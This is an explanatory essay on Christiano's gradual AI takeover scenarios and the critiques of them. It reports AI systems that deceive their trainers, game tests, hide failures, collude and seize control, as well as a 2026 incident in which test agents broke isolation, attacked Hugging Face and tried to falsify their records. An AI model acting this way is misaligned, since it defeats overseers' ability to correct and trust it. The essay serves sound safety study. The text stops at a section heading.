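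These objections make Part I less likely, but they don't show that any of its steps is wrong. Viewers' feedback is a better measure than clicks, but it still measures what people say soon after watching. An assistant that helps people reason well is also hard to train, because users may give higher ratings to one that agrees with them. The objections therefore depend on whether researchers can teach AI to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano presented Part I as what would happen if they could not.

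*Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a LessWrong post, also questions how likely this scenario is. Its author accepts that measurable goals are easier to pursue, but does not see why the resulting scenario is likely enough to worry about.

### Hanson's objection from economics

In April 2019, Hanson replied to Christiano in a post on his own blog, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that a gradual AI takeover did not fit what economists know about agents. He had earlier objected to Yudkowsky's sudden takeover on the grounds that it did not fit what they know about growth.

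In economics, a principal is someone who pays another person, the agent, to act for them. For example, a client who hires a fund manager can't see everything the manager knows and does, so the manager may choose investments that earn him a high commission. The extra money he can extract this way is called an agency rent. The client also suffers an agency failure, because she gets less of what she wanted.

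Hanson thought it plausible that rents and failures grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI agents did twice as much for people, they might also keep or waste twice as much, and people would still be better off. As he understood it, Christiano's scenario required losses to grow so much faster than gains that people ended up in a catastrophe. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and unreliable information about results, but Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse when other things are equal. Most economic models assume perfectly rational agents, yet they typically predict modest losses.

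He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off. He accepted that AI might be special, but thought it was up to Christiano to show it.

Christiano replied that these models usually assume a perfectly rational principal as well. He thought a principal who cannot follow an agent's reasoning has much the same problem as one who lacks information. He also pointed out that the child would be worse off if the king next door had much cleverer ministers. To keep up, the child would have to leave more and more decisions to ministers whose plans no twelve-year-old could understand. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as how able an agent is or how hard it works. He added that some models combine a less rational principal with a perfectly rational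 agent and don't predict huge extra losses.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reported that they had found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, even after asking several specialists. They also found that results in this field depend heavily on a model's exact assumptions. Hanson had mentioned that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principals and agents, but very few of them seem to cover the case he and Christiano were debating.

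Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents, and he said it did not. He expected AI to make people richer in absolute terms, unless there was a conflict, just as a richer China makes Americans richer. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, and ordinary rents could slowly move that share to AI systems. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 30% a year, while people's wealth grows by 10%. After 28 years, people would be about fourteen times richer, but AI systems would control slightly more than half of the world's wealth.

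Economic models of agency do not cover the harm an agent might later do with her earnings. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, whose loss does not count as an agency rent. They concluded that the economic literature provided little evidence for or against Christiano's view, but thought new models could help show how much rent AI systems could extract. Rents might rise as tasks became more complex and harder to monitor, but competition might lower them, because it is easier to copy an AI than to train another human worker.

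Hanson complained that people can say "models are brittle" about any theory. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence. He had claimed only that people who thought AI was a radically different case should have to argue for it. That demand is reasonable, and Christiano's clarification meets only part of it. The clarification shows that the scenario does not need huge rents, but it does not show that AI systems would keep their gains. Hanson noted that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and most of the wealth that AI produces could likewise go to its owners.

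There is a little experimental evidence that AI systems can be disloyal agents. Phelps and Ranson, who announced their 2023 paper *Of Models and Tin-Men* in a comment under Hanson's post, gave two OpenAI language models a simple online shopping task. Both models overrode the objectives of the person they were supposed to serve. But Hanson never denied that AI agents would cause some losses, and an experiment on shopping can't show how large those losses would be across a whole economy.

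Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on a draft of the 2020 review, thought history was evidence against Part I. Since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, but life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that proxies can do more good than harm. Clarke gives a similar example from universities, where the pressure to publish distorts research but plenty of valuable work still gets done. Christiano's argument, though, is about what happens when people can no longer understand institutions well enough to correct them, as they could in all these cases.

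### Why people might never regain control

Part I does not end with AI killing everyone, so it is a permanent catastrophe only if people can't later reverse it. Clarke thought Christiano had left this point unclear. He spent about seventy hours on the question and proposed five reasons why people might fail.

The first is the competition described above. The second is that powerful people would profit from the systems and lobby to keep them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 while American regulators were trying to introduce new rules. The third is that people would honestly disagree about whether there was a problem, especially since the benefits would be easier to measure than the harm.

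The fourth is dependence. After AI had run a city's police for thirty years, the city might have closed its police academy, and nobody would remember how to investigate a burglary. Clarke compares giving up AI with giving up electricity. Even if someone proved that electricity would make the distant future worse, he would expect people to research better power grids and try to discredit the proof rather than stop using electricity.

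The fifth is that the AI systems themselves might resist. Switching off a system that has been raising residents' sense of security would make them feel less secure, at least for a while, so a system with that goal has a reason to prevent it. Clarke thought an AI police service whose task was to minimise complaints by the end of each day would not start a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who kept quiet. A more general system could do much more, such as dividing its opponents or cutting funding for research into better AI.

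Clarke's closest historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. Later, when Māori and British interests diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872, the British had a lot of influence over the country's future.

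Shah found this parallel surprisingly close, and thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control. But another critic argued that none of Clarke's five mechanisms would plausibly cause a permanent catastrophe unless AI systems sought power. Competition and lobbying already make reform difficult, and the critic saw no reason why they should become much worse over several centuries. The New Zealand example supports this objection to some extent. The British wanted land and were prepared to fight for it, whereas a police system whose objective covers only today's complaints would have no such aim. Dependence could still delay reform for a long time, but a society with many generations to rebuild its skills might manage to do so.

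Clarke was also unsure how bad the resulting world would be. People might slowly die out, or they might live comfortable lives with less influence over the future than they could have had. He thought Christiano had something closer to the second in mind, but did not know why it should be more likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

In a footnote, Clarke worried that something like Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued for this possibility in full in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They cite Christiano's essay as related work but begin by asking why governments and markets serve people at all.

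Voting and consumer choice are part of their answer, but they suspect a more important reason is that institutions have never been able to function without people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have it because employers need their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

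If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The comparison supports the direction of the argument, but not necessarily its conclusion. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour.

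Policing shows most clearly how this argument differs from Christiano's. In his example, law enforcement fails people because it optimises complaint figures rather than safety. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if an AI police force did exactly what the government told it. Human officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may not defend a government that mistreats their families. An obedient AI police force would remove both limits. It might also predict a protest and stop it before it began.

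So every AI system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost influence. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions one has in mind. Either way, making each system obey its user would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence.

At first, people could stay wealthy through investments or government payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies can outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces this second outcome to a short chain of events in which AI becomes widespread, people lose their jobs, and they can then no longer afford to live. That version is easier to follow but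 leaves out the loss of political power, which could happen even if everyone received a generous income.

Culture is another route to losing control. In the past, even a very harmful ideology needed living people to believe and spread it, which limited how much harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would be weaker if AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

Kulveit and colleagues think that having governments tax AI companies and share the money might only move the problem, because a state has far more economic power over citizens who live on its payments than they have over it. Owning shares may not be enough either. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who pointed out that the English landed aristocracy had most of the advantages at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

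Another reply is that people would notice and organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. Governments also compete, as in Christiano's account. If some countries gave up part of the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might end up in the countries where people had the least influence.

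Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, taxing AI revenue and building AI representatives that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to delay the process at best, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Opposition and conflict

Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this pessimism comes from leaving out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He says gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who expect to lose their jobs or influence may form movements, elect different governments or resist in other ways. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through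 it.

He also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before such AI exists, which is what Jedlička means by a "social singularity". The future may therefore contain reversals and sudden breaks rather than the steady drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

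His criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and resist, and Christiano expected popular movements for reform. But they mostly treat resistance as likely to fail. Neither account examines in detail when a movement might succeed, although this greatly affects whether the loss of control becomes permanent.

Jedlička's appeal to history has a weakness too. In the past, workers could strike because employers needed them, and soldiers could refuse orders because no machine could take their place. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose this kind of power. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on people, which may also be when the harm is hardest to see.

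## Influence-seeking systems and cascading failure

One critic of Clarke thought people would permanently lose control only if AI systems sought power. Part II of *What failure looks like* is about systems that do. Christiano calls them influence-seeking, meaning their behaviour tends to preserve and expand their control over resources and decisions. They don't have to be conscious or hate people. His present-day examples are living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

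Patterns that seek influence tend to gain it, so they can dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. Christiano thought machine learning might produce them by accident. He expected them to behave well for a long time and then cause a sudden breakdown.

### How training could produce influence-seeking

Training an AI system is a kind of search through possible ways of behaving, which researchers call policies. The training program tries many policies, keeps the ones that score well, and adjusts them further. Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its warehouses and scores it on how many parcels arrive on time. One policy might aim for punctual deliveries, while another might aim to control as much money and equipment as possible in twenty years. A system following the second policy would also deliver parcels on time if it understood the company well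 enough to know that it would otherwise be replaced. The two policies would then get the same score, so training would not favor the first.

Erich Grunewald, who read the essay four years after it appeared, thought this sounded circular. Training keeps whatever improves the score, so he did not see why it mattered that a good score also brings influence. Christiano answered with the example of a policy whose very long-term goal is paperclips. It can infer that it will get them only if it scores well now, so it scores well and training keeps it, even if training never rewards influence.

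Another reader, John Maxwell, brought up a real system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races, but its reward came from collecting power-ups, so it collected them and neglected the race. Maxwell argued that if winning people's trust were the best strategy, the system would have raced properly so that its designers would leave the game running. One could reply that the system had no information about its designers, but Maxwell didn't think such information would help, since fooling a simulated designer earns no power-ups.

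Christiano said he was more worried that influence-seeking would arise by chance inside a system and then survive selection than that a system given a goal would discover that influence helps. The boat is therefore not a very good test of his argument, which applies only once policies understand the world well enough to plan around the people who train them.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They might be the more common result, because influence could be useful for a wide variety of goals, while only a narrow range of goals match what the designers intended. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If it still understood the goal imperfectly at that point, though, a little more influence-seeking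 could raise its score as much as a better understanding would.

He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than just doing the job. A warehouse system that plans a takeover needs more computation than one that only plans deliveries, so developers could favour the second by penalising computation. Kulveit suspected that something similar helps limit influence-seeking patterns in human minds, but he did not know whether it would work for much more capable systems. The difference in computation might also be small, because a system that has already decided to behave well for the next ten years doesn't need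 to reconsider that plan for each delivery.

### Learned optimisation

Christiano described Part II as an instance of "optimization daemons", an older name for goal-directed processes that arise inside a search for something else. A few months later, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) developed a fuller theory of the same problem. It distinguishes the training process, which searches for a high-scoring system, from a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

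The two searches can have different goals. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Similarly, a company might select a system for punctual deliveries and get one with a different goal that happened to produce punctual deliveries during training.

A reader called TurnTrout asked Christiano whether a system might still seek influence if its training penalised doing so. Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that the goal a system is selected for need not be the goal it pursues. A training penalty may teach a system not to seek influence in the situations it was trained on, without removing a goal that would make influence useful elsewhere.

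Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its trainers want so that they will not change its goal. Christiano's paperclip policy would do this. Deceptive alignment explains how ordinary training could produce the treacherous turn without a programmer writing down a dangerous goal.

Christiano's concern is broader, because it does not depend on the details of machine learning. The search could consist of engineers trying to improve an automated company, and the influence-seeking pattern could be spread across many interacting systems. He thought developers might reduce the danger by training the parts of a system separately instead of optimising the whole system for one final result, since people would then understand more of its reasoning. This broader version is harder to investigate, because a researcher can examine a single model for signs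 of a hidden goal, but it is much less clear where to look in an economy.

### Why testing could make things worse

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of policies seek influence and developers test all the policies repeatedly. Much then depends on the quality of the tests.

| Survival in each round | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
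| 50% of influence-seekers, 50% of the others | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% of influence-seekers, 50% of the others | 2% | 11% | 44% | 83% |
| 45% of influence-seekers, 50% of the others | 2% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.09% |

If influence-seekers pass as often as other policies, testing leaves their share unchanged. If they pass 60% of the time and the others pass 50%, the ratio of influence-seekers to others grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Starting at 2 to 98, the ratio reaches about 0.78 after twenty rounds (2/98 × 1.2²⁰), so influence-seekers make up about 44% of the remaining policies.

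The claim that influence-seekers can score well supports only the first row. The second also requires an explanation of why they would do better than other policies. Christiano argued that an influence-seeker would aggressively game whatever standard people applied, because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice is the best way to get power. If a warehouse system without such aims loses forty parcels, it might report the loss and get a lower rating. An influence-seeking system has a reason to hide the loss, and if it succeeds, the company may put it in charge of more warehouses.

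In the third row, the hopeful case, testers are only slightly better than chance at recognising influence-seekers but still remove nearly all of them. That result depends on the tests working equally well in every round, but the influence-seekers left after several rounds would mostly be those the tests had trouble detecting.

It also treats policies as a population, whereas a developer usually trains one system by adjusting it repeatedly. The numbers better fit the later stage when companies and governments choose among finished systems and give more work to the ones that performed well.

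Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. These efforts work only if the people or programs doing the checking have some advantage in knowledge over the systems they check. An accountant can catch a thief because she understands the accounts at least as well as he does. If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to follow, AI will have to do the checking too. But a checking system trained in a similar way could also seek influence, and a more capable system might deceive it or take control of it.

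Tobias Baumann, another reader, pointed out that people and companies already seek influence and societies usually keep this in check to some degree. He thought advanced AI could make the problem better or worse. His examples show that influence-seeking alone doesn't lead to catastrophe. The argument also requires the checks to weaken relative to the systems they are meant to control, which would not happen if people could use AI to greatly improve them.

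### From small failures to a cascade

At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They might make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people consulted them, or help people feel happy.

Christiano imagines some influence-seeking systems failing openly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might start seizing resources and defending itself when people discover its misconduct and try to shut it down. People would generally understand the danger but find it hard to say how large it was. Prevention could be expensive, so governments might wait for a clear warning.

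If people dealt well with small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one. Suppose ten of a company's AI managers are willing to steal from it, and three steal carelessly. The company replaces those three and adds a check that would have caught them. Its losses fall to zero, but the other seven managers are still there. The company has stopped the thefts without learning why its training produces managers that are willing to steal.

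In a later review of the essay, a reader called niplav suggests a reason to expect more warnings. If several systems are waiting for a chance to seize power, each has a reason to act before the others do. Some would probably act too early and fail, which would give people time to respond. Early failures would be less likely if only the most capable systems could recognise the opportunity, or if they could tell how long it was safe to wait.

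Eventually, society might depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. Before that point, people would probably repair the damage from a system that misbehaved and replace it, so behaving well would be the system's best way to keep its influence. Afterwards, the system might gain more by helping to bring down the existing order and controlling what came next, even if its goal had not changed.

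Christiano thought the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when society would first be too weak to recover. For example, a cyberattack might cut off electricity to several large ports. The AI systems that manage food supplies would have never encountered such a shortage and would begin to make bad decisions. Banks' systems would react to the shortage by freezing payments, so the companies that repair the power lines could no longer buy parts. People would panic, stop going to work and ignore instructions. Each failure would put other systems in conditions they weren't trained for.

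Most of this could happen without any influence-seeking. A food-supply system may fail because it was never trained on a port closure, while an influence-seeking system may fail on purpose because it expects to get away with it during a crisis. People might find the two hard to tell apart at the time, but the difference matters afterwards. Engineers can repair a system that made mistakes, but an influence-seeking system might resist, and Christiano expected these systems to be too sophisticated for people to remove.

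Humans could also lose control quietly. As police forces, government offices and armies become more automated, their leaders' control depends on systems with more and more parts. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. They could order an emergency response, but that order would have to go through the same systems. Christiano thought influence-seeking systems might also take control legally or through manipulation. He warned that any precise story of the catastrophe was very unlikely to be right.

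### Whether powerful systems would police one another

Richard Ngo doubted that influence-seeking systems would turn on society together. He wrote that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reasons to police one another and make society more robust. He compared a joint revolt to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. The world might not recover from those coups, but that doesn't make them likely, since the leaders have no strong way to agree on a plan and hold one another to it.

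To illustrate his objection with more invented numbers, suppose a small system controls 1% of the world's resources. If it joins a breakdown, it has a 20% chance of ending up with 10% and otherwise gets nothing. That averages 2%, so it gains by joining. A large system that controls 15% might have a 20% chance of ending up with 40% if it joins, and otherwise get nothing. That averages only 8%, so it does better by protecting the existing order, and it has far more power to do so than the small system.

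Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that a large system might expect people to eventually coordinate to take back the influence they had lost. If it expected them to leave it with only 5%, it would expect to do better by joining the breakdown and getting an average of 8%. A catastrophe might also let it seize resources that people own, or lead people to give it more power because they needed its help.

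Dai did not think the systems would need a firm agreement, either. In China's Warlord Era, which began in 1916, many military commanders became independent rulers around the same time without especially strong coordination. He thought most leaders of rich democracies don't launch coups today because nothing they could do afterwards would be worth more to them than using the power they already have.

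The Chinese example is a good answer to Ngo's claim about coordination. When the central government lost its authority, each commander faced a similar opportunity and had to worry about what the others would do. But the warlords then fought one another, and by 1928 one government had nominally reunited most of the country. The example shows that many agents can break away at once without a plan, but it is weak evidence about whether the result would be permanent. Chinese civilians could also outlast the warlords, but people might not outlast AI systems that no longer needed them.

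Ngo answered that what mattered was whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI systems would not reach that level sooner or later if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said they probably would, but that he was pretty uncertain. It depended on whether attack was easier than defence, how many powerful systems were aligned, how they governed themselves and how willing they were to take risks. (The invented numbers above assume that a system cares only about its average result. A cautious one would want much better odds.)

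Dai also pointed out that peace among the systems might not help people much. If influence-seeking systems expected to gain control of almost everything eventually, they would have no reason to risk a breakdown. For a while, people would keep whatever they still had, but nearly all of the future would belong to AI systems. Ngo's objection is therefore mainly an argument against the sudden breakdown, and does less to show that people would stay in control.

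Ngo later reread the essay for examples of what influence-seeking systems might do, and found it vaguer than he remembered. It said that automated systems would "go off the rails" but not what they would be doing, whether they would need control of armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He lowered his probability of the scenario. Shah, who was optimistic about Part I, still thought Part II was a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

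Ngo's criticism is fair. Christiano had said that any detailed version would probably be wrong, but without more detail it is hard to judge how much automation would make a breakdown irreversible, or to tell when society is approaching that point.

### The Vox article and the speed of the catastrophe

Soon after the essay appeared, a Vox article presented it to a much larger audience. Shulman complained that the article seemed to describe a future in which AI systems don't take control by force. In the article's account, people became irrelevant in Part I, while in Part II society broke down and the surviving machines, which were very persuasive, kept giving advice that some people would follow.

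The article took "influence" to mean influence over other people, as when a company founder persuades investors to give her money. Christiano meant control over resources and decisions in general, and he considered control of the military a central example. Shulman explained that influence-seeking patterns matter for the same reason living things are adapted to survive and spread. Things that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, unless somebody weeds them out. Such systems would have a reason to fight people once they could gain more by doing so.

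Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and that his choice of word had probably encouraged it. He still preferred "influence" because he thought "power" was less specific and more likely to start a debate about what power is. He also said the danger was that very capable systems would eventually be in conflict with people, not that influence-seeking would make AI systems worse at their jobs, as the article had suggested.

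Shulman thought Christiano's language had misled readers too. He argued that whatever route the systems took, they would end up controlling the means of force, and people would be unable to take back control even if they united. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II, that there had been a misunderstanding about how the story ends, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

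But he did not want to overemphasize a war against robots. He expected people to lose before AI systems could defeat a united humanity, because the systems would have easier ways to win. Readers who imagined such a war might conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem, when these would only delay it. He stood by his example of military leaders whose order is ignored.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether AI systems would need armies to take control. She could easily imagine them doing so through persuasion and manipulation, and killing people only as an afterthought. Any use of force might be mostly by people against other people. Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China, including their armies, while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

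In the discussion, Christiano also said he expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an extremely rapid acceleration of technology. He told Shulman that a robot takeover would follow soon after things had gone wrong, perhaps on the order of a year later, depending on how early alignment failed. He admitted that Part I was misleading about this, because it ends with humanity spreading through the stars while human values gradually lose importance, which suggests a much longer decline.

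He had focused on the period before any takeover because he thought it was people's last chance to act. By the time robot armies were killing everyone, it would be far too late. He also thought stories about killer robots made alignment look easier than it was, because developers might prevent obvious killing without solving the deeper problem.

A slow takeoff does not imply a slow loss of control, although the essay calls Part I a "slow-rolling catastrophe". World output could double over four years, as Christiano's definition requires, and people could then have only a year between the first serious loss of control and an armed takeover. The final breakdown might be faster still, since influence-seeking systems would have behaved well in the earlier years. People might have very little warning of a takeover, even after several years of knowing that AI was powerful.

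### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined the attack.

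Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, but they still tried to get a passing score. Some agents assigned work to others, and some took part in experiments that made their own failure more likely but gave the other agents useful information. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

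This is good evidence that many AI systems can fail together. The agents came from several models and nobody had told them to cooperate, but a shared problem and a way to communicate were enough for them to do so. A developer would have missed most of what happened by estimating the danger from one agent and multiplying it by 1,200. The developer would also have been wrong to treat the agents as independent safeguards against one another.

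They do not directly answer Ngo's objection, though. He was writing about powerful systems that would lose a lot in a catastrophe. An agent with an impossible task was going to fail whatever it did, so it had little to lose by cheating. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* points to an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but refusing to join an attack is much less than stopping one.

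The agents' efforts to look honest are closer to Christiano's argument about testing, because they were a response to a test the agents expected. The agents believed that the scoring program would use the record of their work to check that they had found the answer in the intended way, so they did extensive research on how to falsify or delete these records. As far as METR knew, OpenAI had not put such a check in place. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

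The investigation is also an early example of automated checking. The three investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They saw no sign of the deliberate sabotage that Christiano feared from such checkers. But people already could not read all the evidence, even though the systems under investigation were far from taking over the world.

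None of this establishes that the agents were influence-seeking. Breaking into other people's systems gave them more control for a time, but they apparently did it because they thought it would help them pass a test. That looks more like Part I, in which systems pursue a measurement at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. An influence-seeking system would value control beyond the test and might give up a passing score to get it. Some agents did risk their own scores, but they did so to help other agents pass.

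Good scores alone also can't rule out influence-seeking, since Christiano's paperclip policy would also aim for them. METR had better evidence because it could read the agents' reasoning as they worked, and that reasoning was largely about the scoring program. Unless the reasoning was misleading, the simplest explanation is that the agents were trying much too hard to pass.

The activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended, and nobody depended on the agents for food or electricity, so the incident did not become a catastrophe. It gave developers a fairly large warning of the kind Christiano feared they might never get. The warning's usefulness depends on whether they find the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced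 the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address its causes. If OpenAI only blocked the agents' communication route, it would prevent the same attack but leave the training that produced it unchanged.

Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. One LessWrong commenter still called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have.

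## Which parts of the older argument survive without a sudden jump

Bostrom expected a sudden jump in capability, which was part of his reason for concluding that catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace did not expect the jump but still worried about misaligned AI, so they needed other reasons. Adamczewski made this point in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written in February 2019 and published that May. He thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm they described would be existential, meaning that it would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He also found the newer arguments, which existed mainly as a few blog posts, much less detailed than Bostrom's book.

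Rohin Shah, summarising the essay, pointed out that the two arguments depend on different gaps in ability. An AI has to be far ahead of the next-best AI to dominate the world, but AI systems only have to be far ahead of people to take control from them. If ten companies had equally good AI systems, all much better than any person at running a bank, no company would have a lead, but people could still lose control of banking.

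It is less clear why people wouldn't correct the systems while they were still weak. Shah answered that even an obvious fault can be hard to fix, and that a faulty system may be "aligned enough" to be useful. If a coding assistant sometimes hides failed tests but saves a company half its programmers' time, the company will probably keep it.

Adamczewski wanted people who worked on AI risk to say how much their reasons for doing so depended on a sudden jump. Some thought a jump was likely and would work on something else if they changed their minds. Others had reasons that did not involve a jump, or thought even an unlikely jump was their best chance to affect the distant future. A critic who showed that a jump was unlikely would have answered only the first group.

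### The old premises under gradual progress

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about the older argument. Garfinkel's, Adamczewski's and Shah's criticisms show which premises depend on a sudden jump. In the table, "stands" means only that a premise doesn't depend on one, and people may still reject it for other reasons.

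| Premise of the older argument | If progress is gradual | Who argues so |
|---|---|---|
| One system can gain a decisive advantage | Weakens | Adamczewski thinks this requires a jump; Kokotajlo thinks a short lead could be enough |
| People cannot learn from trial and error | Falls in its strict form | Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Shah expect smaller failures first |
| A system behaves well until it can win | Weakens | Adamczewski expects failed attempts at deception first; Christiano expects some systems to wait |
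| It is easy to give a system the wrong goal | Stands | Bostrom's reasons apply at any speed; Garfinkel doubts them on other grounds |
| Power is useful for most goals | Stands | Bostrom's reasons apply at any speed; Garfinkel doubts that they predict what people will build |

Adamczewski thought an AI could take over only if it was much more powerful than every other AI, and that such an advantage would require some kind of jump. That is a little too strong. As Kokotajlo argued, a lead of a few months could be decisive if research became very fast and rivals were slow to copy the leader. But anyone who predicts such a lead under gradual progress has to explain where it would come from.

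Without a sudden jump, the claim that people could not learn by trial and error weakens most, because small failures would come first. Adamczewski thought a moderate jump might cause accidents that killed thousands of people, but that only a very large one could create a single moment on which everything depended. Garfinkel compared gradual progress to climate change. People have not dealt with climate change well, but they are much better off for having seen it coming than if the climate had changed overnight.

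One reader of Adamczewski's essay agreed that slower progress helps but asked how slow it would need to be. He was fairly confident about a 200-year takeoff and less so about anything faster. A thousandfold rise in capability takes about ten doublings, so engineers would have twenty years to study each doubling in a 200-year takeoff and about ten weeks in a two-year one.

Gradual progress should also expose some early attempts at deception. The Hugging Face agents researched how to falsify their records, which is roughly what Adamczewski expected from systems not yet good at deceiving people. If such attempts later became rarer, developers would have to find out whether their systems had become more honest or just better at hiding deception.

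The two remaining premises don't depend on speed, but Garfinkel had doubts about both. Older writers often argued that human preferences are too subtle for anyone to state precisely, so a machine would probably get them wrong. Garfinkel replied that machine learning already produces systems that perform tasks nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters, and asked why human preferences should be different.

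This is a good reply to the claim that machines could not *understand* what people want. But the Hugging Face agents apparently understood how they were meant to find their answers and still tried to cheat. Learning to recognise faces is also easier to supervise, because people can usually tell whether the answer is right, whereas Christiano worried about tasks where they can't.

Garfinkel objected to predicting power-seeking from the number of possible AI designs that would seek power. If an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations leave at least one open. That doesn't mean aeroplanes will fly with open windows, because engineers want them closed. Similarly, most possible goals might make power useful, but developers don't choose goals at random, so one has to ask whether the way people build AI favours harmless systems.

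However, engineers can see an open window, whereas Christiano's influence-seeking systems could look just like harmless ones during training. Garfinkel's objection therefore defeats the argument from counting designs but does not answer Christiano's argument about selection.

Shah also doubted the older arguments because they often imagine an AI with a fixed goal, a model of the world and a way to search for plans. He thought the trained systems of the time looked more like collections of rules of thumb that happened to earn high scores. He expected those rules to become more general without turning into a single goal. People are intelligent too, but they don't pursue power at every opportunity, and others can persuade them to change their goals.

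### Whether the basic assumptions changed

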